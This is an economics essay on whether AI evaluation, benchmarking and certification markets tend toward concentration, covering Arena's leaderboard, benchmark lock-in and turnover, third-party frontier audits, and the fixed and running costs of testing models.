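# Network effects and natural monopoly in AI evaluation and certification

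## What is being sold when an AI system is evaluated or certified?

AI evaluation means testing artificial intelligence systems to find out what they can do, how reliably they do it and what harm they might cause. In certification, an organisation examines a product or company and declares that it meets a written set of requirements, called a standard. AI developers do much of the testing themselves, but a growing number of outside organisations now test, rank and certify AI systems, and some earn a good deal of money from it.

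Older markets for third-party assessment have tended to concentrate. Three agencies issue most of the world's credit ratings, and four accounting firms audit most large listed companies. AI evaluation could concentrate too, because people who compare products benefit from using the same measure, testing has high fixed costs, and an evaluator with many clients has more to lose if it is caught cheating for one of them. How much each reason applies depends on what an evaluator sells and to whom.

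Outside judgement has value because developers know things about their products that others cannot see. A hospital choosing a model, an insurer pricing a policy for a firm that uses AI and a regulator deciding whether to step in all face this gap. The economist George Akerlof showed how such a gap can harm trade in "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970). Suppose half the used cars on sale are sound and worth $10,000 to a buyer, and half are faulty ("lemons") and worth $4,000. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will offer at most the average, $7,000. Owners who want at least $8,000 for a sound car withdraw, buyers realise that only lemons remain, and the price drops to $4,000. Sound cars go unsold, even though buyers would pay $8,000 for a car they knew was sound. An inspector trusted by buyers can restore the trade and charge for doing so.

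Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, expect the same mechanism among developers of "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the most capable. Responsible developers bear the cost of safety work, while less cautious ones can make similar claims for less money. The comparison with used cars is imperfect, since a customer can try a chatbot before paying for it and soon learn whether it writes decent code. A trial reveals much less about rare failures, whether the model would help someone build a weapon, or how well the company protects its systems from theft. A buyer may never learn these things, even after years of use, and has to rely on someone who has checked.

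The buyer cannot easily judge the evaluator either. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate and who can actually do the work". According to Fathom, which campaigns for independent checks on AI, a Fortune 100 company that wants an evaluation calls one of a handful of recognised names. So the lemons problem creates demand for evaluators but also steers it towards the ones people have already heard of.

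### Comparative scores

The most visible product is a score for comparing models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a leaderboard is a published ranking of models by their benchmark results or by users' votes.

Arena, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley in 2023, runs the best-known leaderboard based on user votes. A user sees answers from two anonymous models side by side and votes for the better one. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), users had cast more than 10 million votes by June 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cited their Arena rankings when they launched models.

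Anyone can read Arena's ranking for free. Arena sells a private service, launched in September 2025, that gives AI companies and other businesses detailed analysis based on its users' judgements. Roof and Drew, in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*, name OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the customers. Arena says AI labs want feedback on how to improve their models, while enterprises want to know which model suits them. A lab that buys the service is therefore paying mainly for information about its own product, much as a food company pays for a tasting panel. But the lab also appears in the public ranking, where it has a strong reason to want a high place.

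Other producers of scores have different sources of income. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs many models through the same benchmarks and combines the results into an index, sells subscriptions and commissioned benchmarking. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests models and tracks industry trends, takes on paid partnerships. According to its funding page, it aims to charge at least what industry consultants would and discloses any research sponsorship from industry. It also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio. These investments give it a financial interest in the whole sector, which is a weaker conflict of interest than a contract with one of the developers it scores.

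Most people who rely on scores don't pay for them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes regulators who follow results through public leaderboards and technical reports, and investors who allocate capital partly based on benchmark scores. Neither group needs to buy anything, because a score is useful only once it is public. Producers of scores must therefore get their revenue elsewhere, most obviously from developers.

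### Assessments of models and developers

A second product is a judgement about one developer, covering what its model could do in the wrong hands, whether its safeguards work and whether its account of the risks is sound. METR, a non-profit, studies how far AI systems can act on their own and has reviewed developers' risk reports. Apollo Research focuses on deception by AI models. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation do similar work for governments, sometimes before a model's release.

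Brundage and colleagues report that a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies funds most of these organisations, while public money funds the government institutes. Developers rely on the evaluation results to decide whether to release a model. Governments and the public rely on whatever part reaches them, usually through a system card, a document in which the developer describes a new model's tests and risks.

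*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it and found that developers had carried out 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. The same few outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and in some cases a developer had funded the evaluator that helped assess it. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources funded the outside work, and this concentration was significantly greater than chance would produce. The study could count only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it omits unnamed evaluators and private contracts.

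*Frontier AI Auditing* has the fullest description of how these assessments worked in practice at the turn of 2026. Its forty-odd authors drew on their own experience where no published source existed. They include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would gain work if outside audits became normal. Through these ties the authors know what the contracts allow, but the ties are also a reason for some caution about their recommendations.

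Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators with non-public access mostly test what a model can do, and increasingly what it tends to do, in a few areas: biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, and deception. Far fewer look at the company itself, including its internal use of AI, its systems for catching abuse or how it makes safety decisions. They knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture.

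Evaluators had less access than the word "audit" suggests. Most had only what the paper calls black-box access, meaning they could send queries to a model and read the answers, as any paying customer can. They rarely if ever saw training data, the model's internal workings or basic documentation of how the developer trained it. They usually had a few weeks at most, and often only days. Developers also capped the number of queries at very low levels, updated a model halfway through a test, or substituted a weaker version without notice when their servers were overloaded.

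Outsiders could see little of this. Developers and evaluators negotiated confidential contracts case by case, covering what the evaluator could examine and what it could publish. Some system cards mentioned outside testers without naming them, and Google DeepMind typically named none.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest level, an evaluator relies heavily on information from the company, while at the highest it could rule out significant deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the first level and consider the top two not yet feasible. METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models is one of the few existing assessments they count as reaching the first level.

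Some evaluators have gained more access since then, as Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. But Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues found in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (November 2026) that frontier companies still largely decide what evaluators assess, who tests, who pays and what the public learns.

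An assessment also goes out of date quickly. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version, purpose and setting that the evaluator examined, and that a developer who updates a model needs a new review. A frontier developer may change its product every few weeks, so it is buying something closer to a subscription than a one-time inspection. An evaluator who already knows the company's systems starts each review with an advantage over a newcomer.

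### Certificates of conformity

A company that buys certification gets a yes or no on whether it meets a standard. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, covering its policies, risk assessment, assignment of responsibilities and monitoring of systems. The two bodies do not certify companies themselves. Firms such as A-LIGN, Schellman and the British Standards Institution examine companies against the standard and issue the certificates.

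The company under examination chooses and pays the certifier, but its customers, especially their procurement departments, rely on the result. They need to know what the certificate covers. ISO/IEC 42001 concerns a company's procedures, so a firm can hold the certificate and still sell a model that performs badly.

AIUC, the AI Underwriting Company, links certification to insurance. It has written its own standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), and the idea is that an insurer can offer better terms to a business that meets it. An insurer that relies on the certificate risks its own money, so it has much more reason to care whether the certificate is accurate than a customer who only wants the certificate as a formality.

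Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, speaking to Fathom, concedes that there will always be a perception of lost impartiality in "a pay-for-play business". His answer is accreditation, in which a body checks certifiers' competence and independence and approves them. Accreditors already do this for firms that certify management systems. Fathom finds no equivalent for the people who test AI models, so buyers have the weakest guarantee of an evaluator's competence in the part of the market where they have the least information.

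Separating the three products also shows that concentration could arise in more than one place. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil society groups, divides AI assurance into standards, the methods for checking against them, and the providers who do the checking. A market could settle on one standard and still support dozens of certifiers. It could also have dozens of benchmarks and only a few organisations able to run them properly.

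### The size of the market

No one has published a reliable estimate of the total market for 2026, partly because the word "evaluation" covers everything from software tools to government laboratories. A commercial forecast from GII Research puts the market for AI model evaluation platforms at $1.86 billion in 2025 and $2.36 billion in 2026, but these figures are only a rough guide to the order of magnitude.

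The annualised revenue of Arena, a leaderboard company, rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million by June 2026. Annualised revenue is a recent rate of sales scaled up to a full year. Arena's customers pay for what they use, as The Next Web points out, so the figure could fall as fast as it rose. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). At the same time Arena released an index meant to measure how far AI departs from human values in real use, which moves the company some way towards the business of safety assessment.

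The organisations that specialise in frontier safety are far smaller. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that these organisations employed only a few hundred full-time staff in total. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20, while the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The AI Evaluator Forum, which evaluators set up in December 2025 to agree on shared standards, had eight founding members, all in the United States or the United Kingdom. Most of the commercial money has therefore gone to judging everyday quality, which customers can partly check themselves, and much less has gone to judging dangers that customers cannot check.

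Counts of AI assurance firms are much higher when they include general consultancies and auditors. ICAEW's *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025) reported that the UK government's 2024 survey, now dated, found an estimated 524 firms supplying AI assurance in Britain, with revenues of just over £1 billion. Only 84 of them specialised in it, up from 17 in an earlier count cited in Whittaker's *AI assurance*. Very few of the 524 could test a frontier model for biological risk, so a market with many firms can still have only three or four suppliers for a particular job.

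### Describing and measuring concentration

A network effect exists when a good, such as the telephone, becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Benchmarks are somewhat similar, since a developer's score on a test that no rival has taken is hard to interpret. Where network effects are strong, a market may tip, meaning that a small lead in users attracts most of the remaining users and gives the leader almost the whole market. Multi-homing, the use of several rival products at once, works against tipping. A developer that reports results on fifteen benchmarks in one launch announcement is multi-homing, and it can try a new benchmark without abandoning an old one.

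A natural monopoly is a market that one supplier can serve at lower total cost than two or more could, as with a city's water pipes. Testing may be a natural monopoly if a test is very expensive to design and cheap to run on one more model, even when users do not care whether others use the same test. Whether AI models themselves are a natural monopoly is a different question, and *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that they are not.

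Under a developer-pays arrangement, called issuer-pays in credit rating, the company being evaluated chooses and pays its evaluator. Capture means that the firms being assessed have gained influence over the findings. Developer-pays makes capture easier but does not guarantee it, and an evaluator that takes no fee can still be captured if it depends on the developer's goodwill for future access to models.

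The simplest measure of concentration is market share, the percentage of sales that goes to each supplier. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) combines the shares into one number by squaring each and adding the results. It runs from near zero, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 (100 squared) for a monopoly. The US competition authorities' 2023 merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

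The Next Web wrote in June 2026 that Arena had no direct competitor left after a start-up called Yupp closed in March. But Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates that Design Arena, which also collects users' preferences and sells evaluations to AI labs, reached $60 million in annualised revenue in July. If Arena and Design Arena were the whole market, Arena's $100 million would give it a 62.5% share and leave Design Arena with 37.5%. The concentration index would be 62.5² + 37.5², or about 5,300, far above the official threshold.

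Arena's market share depends on which firms are counted as competitors. Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, says the company competes "for the same dollar" as firms that supply human feedback for training AI, such as Mercor. Mercor's annualised revenue passed $1 billion in 2026, and including it alone would cut Arena's share to under 9%. Revenue shares mean very little for METR or the UK AI Security Institute, because neither depends on selling assessments for its income. Counting the evaluations that appear in system cards, or the developers each evaluator has examined, gives a better picture of how concentrated the work is among a few evaluators.

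## Do benchmarks and leaderboards settle on a single winner?

A benchmark score is more useful when rivals report scores on the same benchmark. Whether this network effect is strong enough to keep an industry on one benchmark, even a poor one, depends on how easily developers can report results on several and how long a benchmark stays useful.

### How a shared test could become a trap

Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro gave the standard account of network effects in "Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility" (1985). In their model, buyers have to guess which of two rival products other people will choose, so more than one outcome can be stable. If everyone expects A to become the common choice, everyone buys A and the guess turns out to be right, but the same could have happened with B.

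Suppose ten AI developers all report test A. A result on A is worth 5 to a developer because it tells customers something about the model, plus 0.5 for each other developer that reports A. Each developer therefore gets 5 + (9 × 0.5) = 9.5. Then someone publishes a better test, B, which is worth 8 plus the same 0.5 for each other developer that reports it. A developer that switches alone gets only 8, because it has no rivals to compare itself with on B. Nobody switches, although all ten would get 8 + (9 × 0.5) = 12.5 if they switched together.

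Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner called this excess inertia in "Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation" (1985) and worked out when it disappears. Suppose the ten developers decide one after another and each knows how much the others like B. Once two have moved, a third gets 8 + 1 = 9 on B. If it stays on A with the remaining seven, it gets 5 + 3.5 = 8.5, so it moves, and everyone after it does too. The first two can foresee this, so they move and all ten end up with 12.5. Inertia comes from uncertainty about what the others prefer. A developer that likes B but doubts whether its rivals do may be willing to follow others to B but not to move first.

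W. Brian Arthur added the role of luck in "Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events" (1989). His users arrive in random order and choose once. Suppose half of them value A at 8 and B at 5, the other half have the opposite tastes, and each earlier user of a product adds 0.5 to its value. If more fans of A happen to arrive early and A gets seven users ahead, its lead is worth 3.5. That is more than the 3 points by which fans of B prefer B, so from then on everyone picks A. Nobody could have predicted the winner from people's tastes, and it need not be the product that would have served them best in the long run.

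All three models assume that each user picks one product, but an AI developer can report A and B together. Suppose that adding B gives information worth 3 and that running it costs 1. A developer that adds B while its rivals do nothing goes from 9.5 to 9.5 + 3 − 1 = 11.5. It gains 2 whatever the others do, so every developer adds B and the trap disappears. Later, when A no longer separates good AI models from bad ones, developers can drop it and still compare their models on B.

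The trap would return if a run cost more than 3, but running an automated test is cheap for a large developer. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents review software designs, has 58 tasks. The most expensive of the 23 agent set-ups it compares cost an average of $4.89 a task, or about $280 for the whole test before the cost of grading. Tests that rely on expert human graders cost far more. A bad result can also hurt a developer, since one that publishes every score will sometimes publish one that puts its model last. Developers can therefore escape the trap easily, but they can also choose the tests on which their models do well.

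### What researchers and developers actually use

Dataset use in academic machine learning became more concentrated for a time. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues studied Papers With Code, a community catalogue linking research papers to the datasets they used. Their main analysis covered 26,691 papers on 133 research tasks, such as face recognition and machine translation, from 2015 to 2020. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if papers use all datasets equally and 1 if every paper uses the same one. The median coefficient reached 0.60 by 2020. After adjusting for each task's size and age, they estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015.

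Researchers kept creating datasets during this period, but they used the new ones less than the established ones. In half of the computer-vision tasks, researchers borrowed at least 71.9% of their datasets from other tasks. Only 7.49% of papers on image generation used a dataset designed for image generation. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use.

A network effect would produce this pattern, since a result on a familiar dataset is easier to publish and compare. High costs would produce it too, and Koch and colleagues point out that large datasets are expensive to build and sometimes need material that few institutions hold, such as medical records. The trend was weakest in language research, where its direction changed with the choice of statistical model. Today's chatbots grew out of that field, so these figures are a poor guide to how AI companies behave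 now.

Company announcements show much less agreement. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark that 11 leading developers highlighted when they released 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. The most common was AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition, which appeared in 46.8% of announcements. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16%.

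Developers also disagreed about what the tests measure. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one, while others listed it under reasoning or agent skills. Developers had helped to create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models, and these allow little comparison when no other developer reports them. OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own.

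Baack and colleagues looked only at blog posts and press releases, which leave out most of the results in longer technical documents. The survey in *SLR-Eval* also included model cards and system cards, though only for coding. It covered 39 releases by six developers (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) in the year to 21 October 2026 and found 26 public coding benchmarks. These were the five most common:

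| Benchmark | Releases (of 39) | Developers (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 34 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 20 | 6 |
| DeepSWE | 18 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 16 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 14 | 3 |

Terminal-Bench, which sets tasks on a computer's command line, appeared in 87% of the releases. That would be close to a monopoly if each release reported only one benchmark, but the average release reported more than four coding benchmarks, and Terminal-Bench accounts for only a fifth of the 173 mentions in the survey. Treating shares of mentions as market shares gives a concentration index of about 920, roughly half the level at which US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated.

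Some fields have not settled on a shared benchmark. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) covers 152 papers on models for satellite and other geographic data. The three most-used benchmarks account for 10.6% of all evaluations, and the other 89.4% are spread over 398 benchmarks. The number of benchmarks that appear in only one paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025. Researchers in this field would benefit from a common benchmark as much as anyone, but that has not led them to adopt one.

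Influence may be more concentrated among the institutions behind the benchmarks than among the benchmarks themselves. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, scored 134 public benchmarks by their academic citations and their popularity with programmers, then divided each score among the institutions of the benchmark's authors. The top three institutions held nearly half the total, and the leader alone held 31%. The exact level is doubtful because the paper's robustness check gives a concentration index of 420, but a single institution with 31% would contribute 31², or 961, by itself.

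### Why voters and models reinforce each other on Arena

Arena has a stronger network effect than any fixed test because its ranking is calculated from its users' votes. It fits a statistical model to all the votes at once to give each AI model a rating, a method Chiang, Zheng and colleagues describe in *Chatbot Arena* (2024). On the rating scale, which comes from chess, a model rated D points above its opponent should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) of their contests.

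Leading models are close together on this scale. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives March 2026 ratings of 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google and 1,481 for OpenAI. The 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI corresponds to Anthropic winning about 53% of the time. Arena would need about 1,000 votes comparing the two models to distinguish that rate from a coin toss with 95% confidence. It would need more than 7,000 to do the same for the eight-point gap between Anthropic and xAI.

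A site with more voters can distinguish closely matched models that a smaller site would have to rank as tied, and developers want their models on the site with the more informative ranking. Each model they add gives people another reason to visit, since they can try it for free, and those visitors vote. Votes also provide evidence about models that have not been compared directly. If users prefer A to C and C to B, this is evidence that they would prefer A to B, so a new model can get a reliable rating from comparisons with a few established ones. A new site has to collect all these comparisons from scratch.

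The effect has limits. If Arena adds models without gaining voters, each model gets fewer votes and its rating becomes less precise.

A rival can't simply combine its votes with Arena's either. A rating measures strength against a particular set of opponents, as judged by a particular crowd, so 1,500 on one site doesn't mean the same as 1,500 on another. The leader probably prefers this. In Katz and Shapiro's model, firms with large networks tend to resist compatibility because it would share their advantage with smaller competitors.

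Developers can still enter their models on several voting sites, and Design Arena's revenue suggests that the market can support at least two. Arena leads in chat, but only one of the 39 releases in the *SLR-Eval* survey included WebDev Arena, its ranking of models by the web applications they build, among its coding results. The value of a place in Arena's main ranking also depends on how much developers can influence it, for instance by testing unreleased models privately.

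### How quickly developers leave a test

AI developers who were locked in to a benchmark would keep using it even when they knew it was bad. SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case of developers switching to a better test. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, gives a model a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and checks its fix with automated tests. Some of its problems were unfair or impossible, so OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 of them and kept 500. It announced the new version in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), and within months developers were routinely reporting scores on it.

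In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on its own coding test, SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had often failed. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly automated tests that rejected correct solutions. Every frontier model that OpenAI examined could also reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for some tasks, which meant that the model had seen those tasks in training. OpenAI asked other developers to stop reporting the test too and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

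A public signal like OpenAI's announcement can overcome the inertia in Farrell and Saloner's model, because each developer learns that at least one important rival is moving. In the *SLR-Eval* survey, 20 releases reported SWE-bench Pro and 16 reported SWE-bench Verified. But the survey doesn't date each release, and its window opened four months before the announcement, so it can't show how many developers kept reporting SWE-bench Verified afterwards.

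DeepSWE, a test of longer programming projects published in May 2026, is harder to explain with the lock-in theory. By late October, all six developers had reported scores on it, in 18 releases.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields, kept its users after its faults became known. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the test's text-only chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published research. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the test's mentions that year came after the report. This is limited evidence of inertia, because the test was new in January and spreading fast, so later months would have had more mentions anyway. But it does show that the published error rate didn't put developers off.

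The test is still becoming less useful as AI improves. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, none of the models they tested reached 10%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which made the test, have released a refined version with 1,000 questions called HLE-Diamond. When Artificial Analysis announced version 5 of its index in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 already scored 68% on it.

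A benchmark gets worse as more people use it, unlike a telephone network. Developers train models for popular benchmarks, and the questions and answers spread online and end up in training data. Lock-in theory leaves this out because it deals with products that keep their value as they spread. Cebrian and colleagues included it in a simulation in which each newcomer either publishes a new benchmark or adopts an existing one. Popularity attracts users to a benchmark, but heavy use makes it less attractive. When no new benchmarks were published, one took over no matter how strongly users disliked overused ones. Even a low rate of new benchmarks broke up the concentration.

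The direction of that result is plausible, but the numbers are suspect. Concentration collapsed in a 10,000-step simulation when each step had about a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a new benchmark. That is an average of about one new benchmark per run, and it is hard to see how a single arrival could turn a monopoly into a varied field. The newcomers in the model also adopt only one benchmark each, unlike real developers.

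Benchmark turnover hurts some developers more than others. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that there are no reported results for frontier models including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, or on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Indian models do best on these tests, so their strongest scores can no longer be compared with the leaders'. The leading models were already close to the maximum score on both tests, though the paper notes that developers may also drop a test for strategic reasons.

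### One test, several set-ups

Two developers that report scores on the same test may have run it differently. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that Epoch runs only 484 of the test's 500 problems, because the others don't work reliably on its computers. In February 2026 Epoch also made major changes to its scaffold, the software that lets a model read files and run commands. An Epoch score from January 2026 is therefore not comparable with one from March, or with a developer's own score on all 500 problems.

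Differences in set-up can reverse a ranking. In *SLR-Eval*, GPT-6 Astra narrowly beats Claude Opus 5.5 when both run at medium reasoning effort, by 0.247 to 0.235. At maximum effort, Opus 5.5 leads by 0.447 to 0.297. Both results are correct, so a company could advertise either model by citing the result that favors it.

This removes much of the comparability that a shared test should provide. An organisation can restore it by running every model itself with one set-up, whether or not the developers agree on what to report. Readers also have a reason to prefer an organisation that covers every important model, which gives the best-known organisation an advantage that no individual test has.

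### What lasts when the tests change

Artificial Analysis has kept its audience while replacing most of what it measures. Version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, VentureBeat reported. Baack and colleagues ranked all three among the four most popular benchmarks of 2025.

In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three tests, removed one and gave more weight to work that models do as agents. A later update, version 4.3, moved Terminal-Bench from edition 2.1 to 4.0 and replaced a test of banking customer service with one whose tasks are private. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests for version 5.0.1, which followed October's version 5. Throughout these changes, readers could still look up a single score under the same name.

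It is less certain how far the market has tipped toward the index. VentureBeat says developers and corporate buyers watch it closely, but that is a journalist's judgement, not a measured market share. Epoch AI also publishes a combined index, and both are free to read. Even so, two indices are fewer than the 26 coding tests developers reported in a single year.

Benchmark names also outlast their contents. The *SLR-Eval* survey merged different editions of the same benchmark, so the 34 releases counted for Terminal-Bench may refer to quite different sets of tasks. Four of the 26 benchmarks have SWE-bench in their names and together make up a third of all mentions. Counting them as one brand, and LiveCodeBench and LiveCodeBench Pro as another, raises the concentration index from about 920 to 1,740, just below the official threshold of 1,800. HLE-Diamond likewise benefits from the reputation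 of the exam it refines.

SWE-bench's format has spread even further than its name. SWE-bench established the pattern of giving a model a description of what the software should do, then running automated tests on the code it writes. Of the 26 benchmarks in the survey, 24 set out the required behaviour in advance and check whether the model achieves it. Developers that know how to run one such test can run the next with little extra work, and readers know how to interpret the score. Formats for reporting results have not converged in the same way. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) tries to put 35 developers' results into a common layout.

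Tipping doesn't always give someone control of the market. Anyone can build a test in the style of SWE-bench without permission, and several unconnected organisations have done so under its name, including OpenAI with SWE-bench Verified and Scale AI with SWE-bench Pro. If developers abandon one, they can move to another without learning a new format. The owner of a headline index has much more power, because it decides which tests count and how much. When Artificial Analysis shifted its weights towards agents in June 2026, models could change places in the ranking without any change in their abilities.

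## Is it cheaper for one organisation to do all the testing?

Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI both run the leading models through tests themselves, so both pay for some of the same work. If a rival has to repeat enough of the cost, testing is a natural monopoly. Writing a good test fits this description well because it costs the same whether the test is used on one model or fifty. Placing a team inside a developer's offices fits much less well, since the evaluator needs another team for the next developer.

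### The cost test

Suppose evaluators test q models a year between them, and let C(q) be the lowest cost at which a single organisation could test that many. Economists call costs subadditive at q if

C(q) ≤ C(q₁) + C(q₂) + … + C(qₙ)

for every way of dividing the models among several organisations, where q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ = q. The market is a natural monopoly if this holds at the quantity customers want. Comparing one evaluator with two equal halves is not enough, because a large evaluator alongside a small one might be cheaper still.

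Costs always pass this test if the average cost per model keeps falling as the number of models tested rises to q. Suppose one evaluator can test 20 models for $3 million, or $150,000 each, and the average cost is higher for any evaluator that tests fewer. If several evaluators split the 20 models, each pays more than $150,000 per model, so together they pay more than $3 million.

One evaluator can also be cheaper than two when its average cost is rising. Suppose an evaluator pays $1 million a year for its office and equipment, plus $10,000 × q² for testing q models, because each extra model means longer hours and more expensive staff. Its average cost is lowest at ten models, at $200,000 each. At 12 models the average has risen to about $203,000 and the total is $2.44 million. Two evaluators testing six models each would pay $2.72 million in total, since they need two offices. Splitting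 the work between two evaluators becomes cheaper only at 15 models, when one would pay $3.25 million and two would pay $3.13 million in total.

Subadditivity concerns only cost. Even if one evaluator could do all the testing at the lowest total cost, it might not win the market or pass the savings on to customers. A market can also end up with one supplier for reasons unrelated to cost.

### What an evaluator pays for

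Writing the tasks is the clearest fixed cost. Humanity's Last Exam offered $500,000 in prizes to the people who wrote its questions, excluding pay for the staff who ran the project. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's test of office work, industry experts built four simulated projects, each lasting several weeks, with 91 tasks and thousands of documents. Checking the tasks also costs money. OpenAI, for example, hired engineers to review problems from the original SWE-bench.

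An evaluator also needs software to run the tests. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) introduced HAL, a shared system for testing AI agents. Setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week before HAL, which cut this to hours. HAL also runs tests on hundreds of virtual machines at once, so an evaluation that might have taken weeks finishes in hours. Each benchmark added to HAL uses the same logging and cost-tracking software, so a large evaluator saves money on every new test as well as on every new model.

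These costs are fixed, because testing one more model does not raise them, but they recur. In October 2026, nine months after the previous major version of its index, Artificial Analysis (2026) added two benchmarks, upgraded three and removed three others. An evaluator whose tests become outdated in a year has to recover the cost of writing them from the models it tests that year.

Once someone has paid to write a public test, any number of evaluators can run it, but if a test is private, a rival has to write its own or get the owner's permission. Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of its index on tests with private questions or answers, which protects the scores from developers who train on the test but makes the index harder to copy. However, an evaluator doesn't have to own the private tests it runs. The index includes a coding test owned by the AI company Cognition and a private set of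 tasks from the software company Zapier, and either owner could let several evaluators use its test.

Secret test questions cost little to store, but using them risks exposing them. An evaluator that tests a model over the internet sends its questions to the developer's computers and has to trust the developer not to keep them. The more developers it tests, the more companies receive the questions, and the sooner it may need new ones.

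Tests for nuclear or biological weapons risks can require classified information. An evaluator then needs secure rooms, protected computers and staff with security clearances, whether it tests one model or 30. A government laboratory may already have these for other work. This is probably the strongest case for having very few evaluators, and it favours public institutes over private firms.

Each evaluator has to negotiate access with each developer, which costs money. Six developers need six agreements if there is one evaluator, and 30 if there are five. Developers pay part of this cost. Each additional evaluator is also another organisation that could leak details of an unreleased model. Standard contracts would reduce the legal work, but not the risk of leaks.

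### The rising cost of running the tests

The cost of computing recurs for every model tested, unlike the cost of writing the test. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at tasks across nine models and nine benchmarks, or roughly $1.84 an attempt. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), which uses data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a larger set of 242 runs cost about $46,000, and testing one agent on eight benchmarks cost a median of about $800.

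Those totals may be too high. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) found that HAL's cost column counted some model calls twice, because the logging software made two entries for the same response and HAL added them together. The reported usage was exactly double the true figure in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. Even if every run had been doubled, the $46,000 would fall only to $23,000.

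The table shows a steep rise in what it cost Artificial Analysis to run one model through its whole index. The 2025 figures come from the education company DeepLearning.AI, in *Benchmarking Costs Climb* and *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*. The 2026 figures come from the news site The Decoder, in *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* and *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*.

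| Period | Model | Cost of one full run |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | GPT-4o | $109 |
| Early 2025 | o3-mini (high effort) | $345 |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5.1 | $859 |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $1,498 |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.2 | $2,304 |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $2,486 |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | $4,970 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | $9,940 |

Press reports disagree about the figure for Fable 5. The index also changed over this period, so the table doesn't measure price rises for a fixed set of tests. Newer models write much more text before they answer, their developers often charge more for it, and the tests have moved towards long tasks. Humanity's Last Exam alone cost Artificial Analysis about $2,200 to run on Fable 5.

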